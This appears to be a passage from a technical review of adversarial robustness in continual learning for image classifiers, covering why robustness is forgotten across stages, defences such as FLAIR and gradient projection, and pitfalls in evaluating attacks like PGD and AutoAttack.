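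The task-incremental setting removes this complication, and there robust accuracy falls more than standard accuracy. With adversarial training and the 200-image buffer, ER's forgetting is 10.23 points for standard accuracy and 36.89 points for robust accuracy. With 5,120 stored images, it is 2.56 points for standard accuracy and 19.34 points for robust accuracy. Robust forgetting exceeds standard forgetting in all eight combinations of method and buffer size that Mi and colleagues tested with adversarial training.

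Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, found a wider gap on Permuted MNIST, where the ten classes stay the same throughout. They combined GEM with a defence that penalises steep changes in the loss. Backward transfer was −1 point on unaltered images and −73 points under AutoAttack. Under PGD it was only −9 points, possibly because the gradients pointed PGD away from effective attacks.

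A model can thus keep nearly all its accuracy on an old class and still lose its resistance to attacks on that class. Researchers have proposed three main causes of this loss.

### Attacked new images push down the scores of old classes

Suppose the model is at stage 2 of the running example and is given an attacked photograph of a bird. The attack lowers the probability the model assigns to "bird", so the total probability of the wrong classes, some of which are old classes, must rise. The model might assign the unaltered photograph probabilities of 0.90 for bird, 0.05 for cat, 0.04 for airplane and 0.01 for automobile, and the attacked version 0.30 for bird, 0.20 for cat, 0.45 for airplane and 0.05 for automobile.

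Training with the usual cross-entropy loss then corrects the scores. If hᵢ is the score of class i before the network converts scores to probabilities, and pᵢ is the resulting probability, the gradient is

∂L/∂hᵢ = pᵢ for each wrong class, and p_y − 1 for the true class y

Gradient descent therefore lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to its probability. In this example, the gradient on the "airplane" score is 0.04 for the unaltered bird image and 0.45 for the attacked one, about eleven times as large.

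The push also lowers the airplane score of real airplanes. In an ordinary output layer, a class's score is the dot product of its weights and the image's features. The update subtracts a multiple of the attacked bird's features from the airplane weights, and the attack worked by making those features resemble an airplane's. Training on replayed airplanes counteracts this, but the buffer holds few of them.

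Mi and colleagues call the result accelerated forgetting. When they trained ER with a 200-image buffer, attacked images produced larger gradients than unaltered ones, especially early in training. Adversarial training also increased the forgetting of standard accuracy in the class-incremental setting, from 60.00 to 80.58 points with the small buffer and from 15.35 to 37.72 with the large one. In the task-incremental setting, where old and new classes do not compete at test time, the increases were only 5.23 and 1.85 points. This difference is expected if the explanation is correct, but adversarial training changes much else about a network, and they measured the gradients over all classes together.

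Cho and colleagues describe the same conflict in terms of distillation. One part of the loss is meant to preserve the old model's scores for the old classes, while the other lowers those scores whenever an attack has raised them. They therefore compute the loss for new images only on the outputs for new classes, so that training on an attacked image of a bird no longer directly lowers the airplane score.

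Their ablation, which removes parts of the method one by one, tests the mechanism fairly directly. On Split-CIFAR-10 without a buffer, plain adversarial training had an R-BWT of −72.36 and a final robust accuracy of 16.30%. Restricting the loss to the new classes' outputs, without distillation, improved R-BWT to −53.34 but lowered final robust accuracy to 11.07%. Adding distillation on the old classes' outputs raised R-BWT to −28.41 and final robust accuracy to 16.60%. The push on old classes therefore seems to contribute to forgetting, but removing it does not preserve robustness unless something else keeps the old classes' scores stable. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the restricted version also uses a different form of cross-entropy.

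Mi and colleagues weaken the push against old classes without removing it. Before computing the loss, they subtract a larger amount from the scores of classes with fewer training images. At stage 5 with a 200-image buffer, each old class has about 25 images and each new class has 5,000. Leaving aside an adjustable constant, the subtracted amounts differ by ln(5,000/25) = 5.3, which makes an old class count for 200 times less in the probabilities relative to a new class. The gradient from an attacked truck image then lowers the "airplane" score much less.

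With TRADES as the training method, this adjustment reduced robust forgetting from 64.95 to 21.77 points, but raised final robust accuracy only from 15.72% to 18.58%. Much of the reduction in forgetting came from a lower starting point, as the average of each stage's best robust accuracy (using the final score for the last stage) fell from about 68% to 36%. With plain adversarial training instead of TRADES, even the full set of Mi and colleagues' additions reduced robust forgetting by only 1.73 points. The evidence that the push causes forgetting is much stronger than the evidence that it is the main reason incremental models end up so much less robust than jointly trained ones.

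### The loss surface around old images changes

The second explanation concerns how sharply the model's output changes near an image. Let f be one of the output scores, x an image and δ the attacker's change. A Taylor expansion approximates the score of the attacked image:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ

The gradient ∇f(x) contains the slope of the score with respect to each pixel value. The Hessian H(x), the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature, which is how these slopes change as the image changes. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the slope term is at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and the curvature term is at most ½ · λ · nε², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction and n is the number of pixel values. If the slopes and curvature are both small, the surface is flat and no permitted change moves the score far.

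There is good evidence outside continual learning that the curvature of the loss with respect to the input affects robustness. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature. They then penalised curvature directly, without adversarial training, and obtained comparable robustness.

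In incremental training, nothing ensures that the surface around airplanes stays flat while the model learns ships. Let Δf = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the model's response to an attack. Subtracting the response of the model that had just learned stage i from the response of the final model gives

Δf_T − Δf_i ≈ (∇f_T − ∇f_i)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀ(H_T − H_i)δ

The response to the same change can therefore alter even if the score of the unaltered image stays the same. Standard accuracy depends on f(x) alone and misses this entirely. Cho and colleagues measure the two differences on the right as gradient forgetting (GF) and Hessian forgetting (HF):

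GF = (1/(T−1)) · Σᵢ E‖∇f_T(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖₂

HF = (1/(T−1)) · Σᵢ E‖H_T(x) − H_i(x)‖_F

E is the average over the test images of stage i. Both norms are the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a vector or matrix.

FLAIR (flatness-preserving adversarial incremental learning for robustness) is designed to keep these differences small. Computing Hessians during training would take a great deal of computation, since a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and a full Hessian has more than nine million entries. FLAIR instead uses Δf, the score of the attacked image minus that of the unaltered one. The subtraction cancels f(x) and leaves the slope and curvature terms. For each training image, FLAIR computes Δf with the current model and with a saved copy of the previous one, and penalises the difference. It adds this flatness term to the restricted loss on new classes and the distillation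 on old ones.

| Method | GF, Split-CIFAR-10 | GF, Split-CIFAR-100 | HF, Split-CIFAR-10 | HF, Split-CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.641 | 1.832 | 2.184 | 2.475 |
| EWC with adversarial training | 1.834 | 1.745 | 2.841 | 2.629 |
| FLAIR without the flatness term | 0.964 | 0.561 | 1.139 | 0.616 |
| FLAIR | 0.582 | 0.492 | 0.665 | 0.539 |

The flatness term reduces both measures by about 40% on Split-CIFAR-10 and 12% on Split-CIFAR-100. Most of the difference between FLAIR and plain adversarial training remains without the term. On Split-CIFAR-10 without a buffer, adding it improved R-BWT from −28.41 to −22.09, PGD accuracy from 16.60% to 18.42% and AutoAttack accuracy from 15.84% to 17.02%. The PGD gain is small but larger than the variation between FLAIR's runs, which ranged from 18.02% to 18.84% over four seeds.

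These results show that the flatness term helps, but they do not establish that it helps by preserving flatness. GF and HF measure any change in slope or curvature, so they would also rise if the surface became flatter. They also do not track forgetting closely across methods. On Split-CIFAR-10, EWC has the highest GF and HF of all the methods Cho and colleagues measured, but its R-BWT of −58.98 is better than plain adversarial training's −72.36. The flatness term compares complete responses to an attack, including the higher-order terms that the Taylor approximation drops, so it may work simply because it trains the new model to react to attacks as the old one did. The dropped terms may be significant because a change of 8/255 in every pixel value, though tiny for each pixel, has a total Euclidean length of about 1.7, which is 55 times as large.

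Kim and Lee provide separate evidence that the surface becomes steeper, not just different. On Split-MNIST, they found that the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the input grew from stage to stage, as did the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. They suggest that a model needs finer and steeper boundaries to separate more classes. However, their models were not adversarially trained, so the models had no acquired robustness to lose. The loss gradient also tends to be larger for misclassified images, so ordinary forgetting could account for some of the growth.

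Flatness does not guarantee robustness either. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) proves that flatness implies robustness only in a local neighbourhood, and shows that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. This is especially relevant to incremental models, because a model that has forgotten airplanes and confidently labels them all as ships may have a very flat surface around each of them, even though its robust accuracy on airplanes is zero.

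### Gradient projection

Ru and colleagues' double gradient projection (DGP), which predates FLAIR's published version, intervenes on the slopes more directly. It extends gradient projection memory (GPM), which restricts weight updates to keep old outputs stable. If X contains a layer's inputs from old images and W its weights, the layer computes XW. An update ΔW with XΔW = 0 leaves that result unchanged, because X(W + ΔW) = XW. Requiring this for every possible direction would prevent all learning, so GPM protects only the directions in which the old inputs vary most. DGP adds a second condition of the same form, with X replaced by its derivative with respect to the original image, to keep the slopes of the old outputs approximately constant as well.

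On Permuted MNIST, backward transfer under AutoAttack was −1 point for DGP and −11 for GPM, although both lost only 1 point on unaltered images. Ru and colleagues also confirmed that the slopes on first-stage images stayed more similar to their original values with DGP. Since the two methods differ mainly in that DGP protects the slopes, this is perhaps the clearest evidence that changes in the slopes reduce robustness.

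DGP works less well on harder images. On Split-CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy was 36.6% for DGP and 34.4% for GPM, with almost identical backward transfer of −12 and −13 points. The attack budget was only 2/255, because at the usual budgets every method lost most of its robustness on a stage after learning two or three more. Each stage also had its own first and output layers, so the model had to be told which stage an image came from. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that protecting more directions leaves less room for learning.

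Their Split-CIFAR-100 table appears to contain an error that affects a comparison from *SHIELD*. For all eight methods, accuracy is higher under FGSM than on unaltered images (for example, 56.8% against 30.5% for EWC and 58.2% against 53.7% for GPM). An attack should not improve accuracy by 26 points, so a column may be mislabeled. *SHIELD* gives the same AutoAttack figures for these two methods but lists 56.8% and 58.2% as their standard accuracies. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, EWC and GPM are not a reliable example of two models with similar standard accuracy but very different robustness.

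*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) suggests another reason why projection may fall short. It argues that training on a new stage acts like an attack on old knowledge, made on the weights instead of the pixels. The updates tend to align with the few directions in which the old stages' loss rises steeply, far more than chance would explain. Existing projection methods remove the alignment that arises in the forward pass, but not the alignment that arises in the backward pass. This is an account of ordinary forgetting, and it concerns how steeply the loss rises as the weights change, as does *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), not how steeply it rises as the image changes.

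### There are too few old images

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and incremental models have very little for their old classes. To isolate one consequence of this shortage, Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adeversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning*, ran a toy experiment without incremental stages. They trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, using either equal numbers from each group or a ratio of 1 to 9.

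| Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, balanced | 100.0 | 43.6 |
| Adversarial, balanced | 99.2 | 69.6 |
| Ordinary, imbalanced | 100.0 | 46.2 |
| Adversarial, imbalanced | 93.4 | 52.6 |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 26 points with balanced data but only 6.4 with imbalanced data. It also lowered standard accuracy by 0.8 points with balanced data and 6.6 with imbalanced data. The imbalance did no harm under ordinary training. Kwon and Kim explain that attacked points from the large group spread toward the small group, which has too few points to hold the boundary in place, so the boundary shifts into the small group's region.

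Forgetting cannot explain the result, because this model never learned in stages. But the smaller group had few points overall as well as fewer than the other group, so the experiment does not separate the effect of scarcity from that of imbalance. The result may also not carry over to photographs, which are much more complex than two crescents of points.

Kwon and Kim's remedy, external adversarial training, avoids attacks that cross from new classes to old ones. At each stage, a temporary second model learns only the new classes through adversarial training. The main model then trains on the attacked images this second model produced, along with the unaltered and replayed images. On Split-CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, this raised robust accuracy from 16.68% to 23.43% and standard accuracy from 58.18% to 62.76%. The gap in robustness appeared at stage 2, the first stage with old classes.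 However, the test used only four steps of PGD, a weak attack under which even undefended ER scored 15.48%.

Experiments with larger buffers provide more realistic evidence. When Mi and colleagues increased the buffer from 200 to 5,120 images, the robust forgetting of adversarially trained ER fell from 69.58 to 41.66 points. This confirms that old data help. However, a larger buffer also reduces ordinary forgetting and counteracts the push on old scores, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scarcity.

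Cho and colleagues tried to compensate by randomly changing the colour, shape and position of the training images more heavily. Adding these changes to FLAIR without a buffer raised PGD accuracy from 18.42% to 22.42%, while R-BWT worsened slightly from −22.09 to −24.66. The same changes had almost no effect when added to plain adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 16.42%, about the level of a model that retains only what it learned in its last stage. More varied images seem to help once another mechanism retains the old classes, but they do not retain those classes on their own.

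Task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA), which Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, proposed, creates new training images near the boundary between old and new classes. It collects the images that the model misclassified under attack in the previous pass through the data. It then blends an old one, x_o, with a new one, x_n:

x̄ = λx_o + (1−λ)x_n, with λ between 0.45 and 0.55

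TABA blends the two labels in the same proportions. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images, it reached 19.74% AutoAttack accuracy and 65.97% standard accuracy, compared with 16.71% and 60.36% for adversarially trained iCaRL. Cho and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of the blending.

Bai and colleagues also tried storing images from near the boundary in the buffer, and AutoAttack accuracy dropped to 10.88%. Mi and colleagues do the opposite and store images that are hard to attack. Adding this to their score adjustment reduced robust forgetting from 21.77 to 9.61 points and raised robust accuracy from 18.58% to 19.81%. The choice of stored images can therefore affect robustness even when their number stays the same.

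## How can a tester tell whether the attack was strong enough?

When an attack fails to change a model's answer, the image may be safe, or the attack may have missed a change that would have worked. Only a successful attack is conclusive, because it proves that the model can make an error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

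The robust accuracy measured in a test is therefore an upper bound. True robust accuracy, the share of test images that no change within the budget can turn into an error, may be much lower. A lower bound has to come from a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers every permitted change at once. For a given model, test set and budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

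Kim and Lee have this the wrong way round when they describe AutoAttack as giving a lower bound on robustness.

More attacks can only tighten the upper bound, provided that the tester combines their results image by image. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, PGD fools it on images 1 to 50, and a second attack fools it on images 41 to 70. Accuracy is 50% under PGD alone and 70% under the second attack alone. Together, the attacks fool the model on 70 images and leave an accuracy of 30%, so even the lower separate figure is 20 points too high.

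A weak attack can also hide forgetting. Ru and colleagues' GEM model lost far more robustness on earlier stages when measured with AutoAttack than with PGD.

### Why PGD can miss errors

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD's results depend heavily on its step size. With a fixed step, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so a large number of steps does not make an attack strong. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically, and the tester chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found.

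The other weakness is the cross-entropy loss that PGD usually tries to raise. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓh_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓhᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

where h stands for the scores, p for the resulting probabilities and y for the true class. If the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes none of its answers, but it turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 200. The probability of a wrong class is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to follow, although the network is no safer than before.

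Croce and Hein found almost exactly this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) discusses such rounding errors as a root cause of overestimated robustness.

To avoid the problem, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

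DLR = −(h_y − h_j) / (h₍₁₎ − h₍₃₎)

Here h_j is the highest score of a wrong class, and h₍₁₎ and h₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. Across 43 defended models, average accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. It was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, so changing the loss lowered accuracy much more than changing the step rule.

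### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two attacks that search in other ways.

| Part | How it searches | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient away from the true class | 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Follows the gradient toward each of nine wrong classes in turn | 100 iterations per class |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a chosen class | 100 iterations for each of nine classes |
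| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

Croce and Hein tried the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case, AutoAttack or a variant that needs slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Researchers continue to develop new attacks, including the one in *SDM* (2026).

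The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four because it also uses the fourth-highest score. Each stage of Split-CIFAR-10 has only two classes, so a tester who keeps only those two outputs, as the task-incremental setting suggests, cannot run AutoAttack in its standard form.

### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

Three of AutoAttack's four parts follow gradients, so they can fail if the gradients are useless. Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when the design of a defence makes them useless, and they distinguish three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds pixel values before classifying the image. Stochastic gradients change from one evaluation to the next because the defence adds randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or become enormous over very long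 chains of computation. In all three cases, harmful changes exist but the attack cannot find them.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker can keep the rounding step when computing the model's answer and ignore it when computing the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks using such techniques broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training.

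Adversarial training can also produce misleading gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review combined with a testing tool, cites work by Li and others in which TRADES, an adversarial training method, did so at some batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights.

Incremental methods can also use decision rules that a standard attack does not target. iCaRL assigns an image to the class whose average features are closest to the image's own, so an attack that raises the loss of an ordinary output layer targets a rule that iCaRL does not use. An adaptive attack would push the image's features away from the true class's average and toward another class's.

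### Sanity checks

Carlini and others published guidelines for such tests in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises them as advice to use adaptive attacks, apply several different kinds of attack, and verify that each attack has converged. A tester can check convergence by increasing the number of iterations until accuracy stops falling, but this is not enough on its own, as the plateaus reached by fixed-step PGD show. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness.

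Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

| Warning sign | Why a working attack should not produce it |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | Many well-chosen small steps can reach any image that one large step can |
| An attack without access to the network beats one with full access | The better-informed attacker could use the same method |
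| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the image entirely |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | A directed search should do better than guessing |
| A larger budget does not increase success | It permits every change that the smaller budget permits |

Other researchers began to treat these signs as a complete test and accepted defences that showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case. A warning sign is a good reason to distrust a result, but its absence is only weak evidence for the result.

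The software needs checking as well. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same limit on computation for each attack. They scored every attack by how closely it approached the best combined result of all attacks over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Many libraries also return the image from the last step instead of the most damaging image found along the way.

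A tester can check the installed attack by running it on an undefended copy of the model. Accuracy should fall close to zero at a normal budget, as it did for the rehearsal models that Mi and colleagues trained without a defence. If it does not, something is probably wrong with the attack. An attack that passes this check may still be too weak for a defended model.

### Do small buffers obfuscate gradients?

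Mi and colleagues name gradient obfuscation as one of two main obstacles to robust continual learning, alongside accelerated forgetting. They argue that a model overfits the few old images in its buffer, which biases the gradients used to create attacked images. They classify this effect as a special form of shattered gradients. To measure it, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of robust incremental models and those of a robust jointly trained model. A value of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. On Split-CIFAR-10, similarity was higher with 5,120 stored images than with 200, and their additions to the training method also raised it.

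This differs from the original meaning. Two networks with different weights compute different functions, so their gradients can differ even when both are correct. A shattered gradient misleads the attacker about the network that produced it, so that network looks more robust than it is. Mi and colleagues, however, use their measure to explain why incremental models are less robust. Bad gradients could make a model less robust if they weakened the attacks used in training, but low similarity to another model's gradients is not evidence that they did.

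Gradient directions are a doubtful guide to robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The similarity between gradients at successive steps was about the same in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before a network made its first mistake distinguished them better. Durgule compared gradients within each network rather than between networks, so the result is a reason for caution about the claim but does not refute it.

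A more direct test is to run a stronger attack and see whether it finds many errors that PGD missed. For ER with plain adversarial training and 200 stored images, class-incremental accuracy is only 0.92 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. With 5,120 stored images, it is 0.59 points lower. There is little sign that PGD overestimated either model's robustness, or that the smaller buffer made much difference to the gap.

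The *Supplementary Materials* to the same paper report a more worrying result for TRADES. In the class-incremental setting, ER with TRADES and 200 stored images had a "defense success rate" of 15.53% against AutoAttack but only 7.55% against RayS, an attack that uses only the class a model predicts. RayS gave the lower figure in four of eight such comparisons. An attack limited to predictions should not beat one with full access to the network, and TRADES is the training method for which Li and others reported misleading gradients.

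The evidence is still weak, because the supplement does not define the success rate and the runs with TRADES varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.11 points in standard accuracy across seeds. Running both attacks on the same trained model and combining the results image by image would show whether AutoAttack missed so many errors.

Mi and colleagues proposed storing only hard-to-attack images to reduce obfuscation, but this also had mixed results. Adding this rule alone to ER with TRADES raised accuracy under PGD from 51.33% to 59.50% in the task-incremental setting but barely changed it in the class-incremental setting, from 15.72% to 15.50%.

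### An adaptive attack that was weaker than the standard one

Mi and colleagues did run an adaptive attack on their own method. During training, the method subtracts larger amounts from the scores of old classes, and the adaptive versions of PGD and AutoAttack made the same subtraction while searching for harmful changes. These are the class-incremental results for ER with TRADES and their additions, with 200 stored images:

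| Attack | Accuracy left by the standard version (%) | Accuracy left by the adaptive version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.34 | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 19.85 | 23.99 |
| AutoAttack | 18.35 | 41.76 |

They conclude that their method keeps its robustness under adaptive attack. But the adaptive AutoAttack removed less than two points of accuracy in one experiment and between 2.6 and 4.5 points in the other three, so it hardly tested the model.

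They suggest that the subtraction makes the attack overfit. A simpler explanation is that AutoAttack skips images that the model already misclassifies. The subtraction may cause many images of old classes to be misclassified during the attack, so AutoAttack returns them unaltered. If the final test uses the ordinary scores, the model classifies those images correctly and they count as robust. PGD alters every image, which would explain why its figure changed much less. Whatever the cause, the model's robust accuracy is at most the 18.35% measured under standard AutoAttack, and the adaptive result provides no extra evidence of robustness.

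### Attacking the wrong outputs

AutoAttack should cause at least about as many errors as 20-step PGD, since it includes a 100-iteration version of the same attack. In the main results of Mi and colleagues, however, it often caused fewer in the task-incremental setting. A similar mismatch might explain this more widespread anomaly. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack on Split-CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images.

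| Training method with ER | PGD, class-incremental | AutoAttack, class-incremental | PGD, task-incremental | AutoAttack, task-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 7.20 | 7.01 | 21.16 | 24.04 |
| TRADES | 5.35 | 5.01 | 26.68 | 29.19 |
| FAT | 6.12 | 5.93 | 23.48 | 26.75 |
| SCORE | 0.75 | 0.51 | 4.88 | 11.97 |

Across both datasets and all buffer sizes, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD in 25 of 28 task-incremental results and in none of the 28 class-incremental ones. This pattern is too regular to be due to chance. The differences are all below one point on Split-CIFAR-10 but average 2.4 points on Split-CIFAR-100. For SCORE the difference is 7 points, and the standard deviations of the two figures are about a quarter of a point.

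One possible cause is that the attacks worked on the outputs for all classes, and the tester then restricted the model's answer to classes from the correct stage. For example, a model might learn airplanes and automobiles in stage 1 and birds and cats in stage 2. The tester gives it an image of a cat and the stage number, 2. The scores below are invented.

| Image | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Answer among all four | Answer within stage 2 |
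|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | cat | cat |
| Attack on all outputs, stopped at first success | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | airplane | cat |
| The same attack, continued | 3.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | airplane | bird |
| Attack on the stage 2 outputs only | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | bird | bird |

The attack in the second row stops as soon as "airplane" has the highest score. Restricting the answer to stage 2 rules out "airplane", so "cat" has the highest score again and the test counts the image as robust. PGD with a fixed number of steps continues after the first success, lowering the "cat" score until "bird" overtakes it as well. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its attacks has succeeded, so under this hypothesis it would be stronger than PGD in the class-incremental setting and could be weaker in the task-incremental setting, as in the published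 results.

Mi and colleagues do not clearly state in the paper or its supplement which outputs the task-incremental attacks used, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Some of it supports the hypothesis. The standard AutoAttack cannot run on the two outputs of a Split-CIFAR-10 stage, so they must have either given it more outputs or modified it.

Two of the reported results count against the possibility that AutoAttack used all outputs and skipped images that were already wrong. For SCORE, standard accuracy is 76.90% when the model is given the stage and 30.10% when it is not, so 46.80% of the test images are classified correctly within their stage but incorrectly among all classes. The attack would have skipped these images, so at least 46.80% of the test images would still have been correct within their stage, but only 11.97% were. For ER with plain adversarial training on Split-CIFAR-10,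 the figure should have been at least 56.31% but was 44.69%.

The other evidence comes from the adaptive attack. In the task-incremental setting, the subtraction barely changed AutoAttack's result, from 59.59% to 58.32%. The method subtracts the same amount from all classes of a stage, so one would expect little change if the attack had compared only those classes. The hypothesis could still be correct if the attack code did not skip any images, but nothing published confirms it.

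A tester can avoid the problem without knowing its cause. The attack should use exactly the outputs that determine the final answer, and an image should count as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under both PGD and AutoAttack. In the published results, the lower figure is the better estimate, so SCORE's task-incremental robust accuracy is at most 4.88%, not 11.97%.

### When one step beats forty

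The attack success rates that Kim and Lee report for Split-MNIST show the first of the five warning signs. GDumb trains a new network using only the images in its buffer. Single-step FGSM fooled the final GDumb model on 13.1% of the images it had classified correctly, while 40-step PGD fooled it on 12.7%. FGSM also had the higher rate against ER-ACE, 15.5% compared with 14.9%. The two attacks tied at 95.3% against iCaRL, and PGD was slightly ahead against ER-AML, a relative of ER-ACE.

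The step size offers an explanation that does not involve obfuscated gradients. Kim and Lee divided the budget of 0.3 by the number of steps, which gives 0.0075. If PGD starts from the original image, a pixel can then reach the edge of the budget only if all 40 steps go in the same direction. If the gradient has the opposite sign for four of them, the pixel changes by only 36 − 4 = 32 steps, or 0.24, whereas FGSM always uses the full 0.3. Mi and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255, which add up to five times their budget of 8/255, so a pixel can reverse direction and still reach the edge. Their step is a quarter of the budget, which Croce and Hein found to be the most effective fixed step size for PGD in their experiments.

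AutoAttack confirms that PGD was too weak here. Its success rate was 15.0% for GDumb, 18.8% for ER-ACE and 17.6% for ER-AML. On Split-CIFAR-100, where Kim and Lee used the same rule with ten steps, PGD did beat FGSM when both attacked the final model directly, but AutoAttack succeeded on another 2.4 to 5.2% of the images. Comparing only FGSM and PGD on that benchmark would have given a tester no sign that PGD was too weak.

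Even AutoAttack's success rates on Split-MNIST are suspiciously low for three undefended networks attacked with a budget of almost a third of the pixel range. A sensible next test would be to raise the budget and check that accuracy falls to zero.

### What a certificate adds

*SHIELD* approaches the problem from the other side, with interval bound propagation. Instead of one image, the network receives an interval for each pixel value, from x − ε to x + ε. Each layer then computes an interval that is certain to contain every possible output. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, an interval with midpoint μ and radius r becomes

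μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that never decreases is simply applied to both ends of the interval. The model is certifiably robust on an image if the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class. No attack within the budget can then succeed, however clever it is.

An image without a certificate may still be safe. Take a one-layer network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. Let the "cat" score be 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the "dog" score x₁ + 2x₂. The "cat" interval runs from 1.4 to 2.2 and the "dog" interval from 1.0 to 1.6. They overlap, so the certificate fails. But the difference between the two scores is x₁, which cannot fall below 0.4, so "cat" always wins. The bounds are too loose because the lowest "cat" score and the highest "dog" score come from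 different images. With a budget of 0.05, the intervals no longer overlap and the certificate succeeds. This looseness can build up from layer to layer in deep networks, and *SHIELD* acknowledges it as a limitation.

The method trains the network on both these worst-case scores and ordinary ones. It also blends pairs of training images and uses smaller intervals for blends that are far from both originals, which keeps the bounds tighter. To limit forgetting, it penalizes changes to the weights that its second network generates for earlier stages.

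With blending, this version reached 67.45% standard accuracy and 63.08% AutoAttack accuracy on Split-CIFAR-100 in the task-incremental setting. In the class-incremental setting, *SHIELD* reports 23.11% and 15.17%. The AutoAttack figures are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy. *SHIELD* reports certified accuracy only in graphs, for models trained with one seed. It is close to standard accuracy, but the training interval on Split-CIFAR-100 was only 0.005, or about 1.3/255, compared with the usual attack budget of 8/255.

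The attacks used the settings of Ru and colleagues, whose perturbation budget on this benchmark was 2/255. That budget is small enough for less protected models to do well. A model trained without the interval part of the loss still had 56.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. Also, certified accuracy at 1.3/255 and attack accuracy at 2/255 apply to different budgets, so the difference between them does not show how much remains uncertain.

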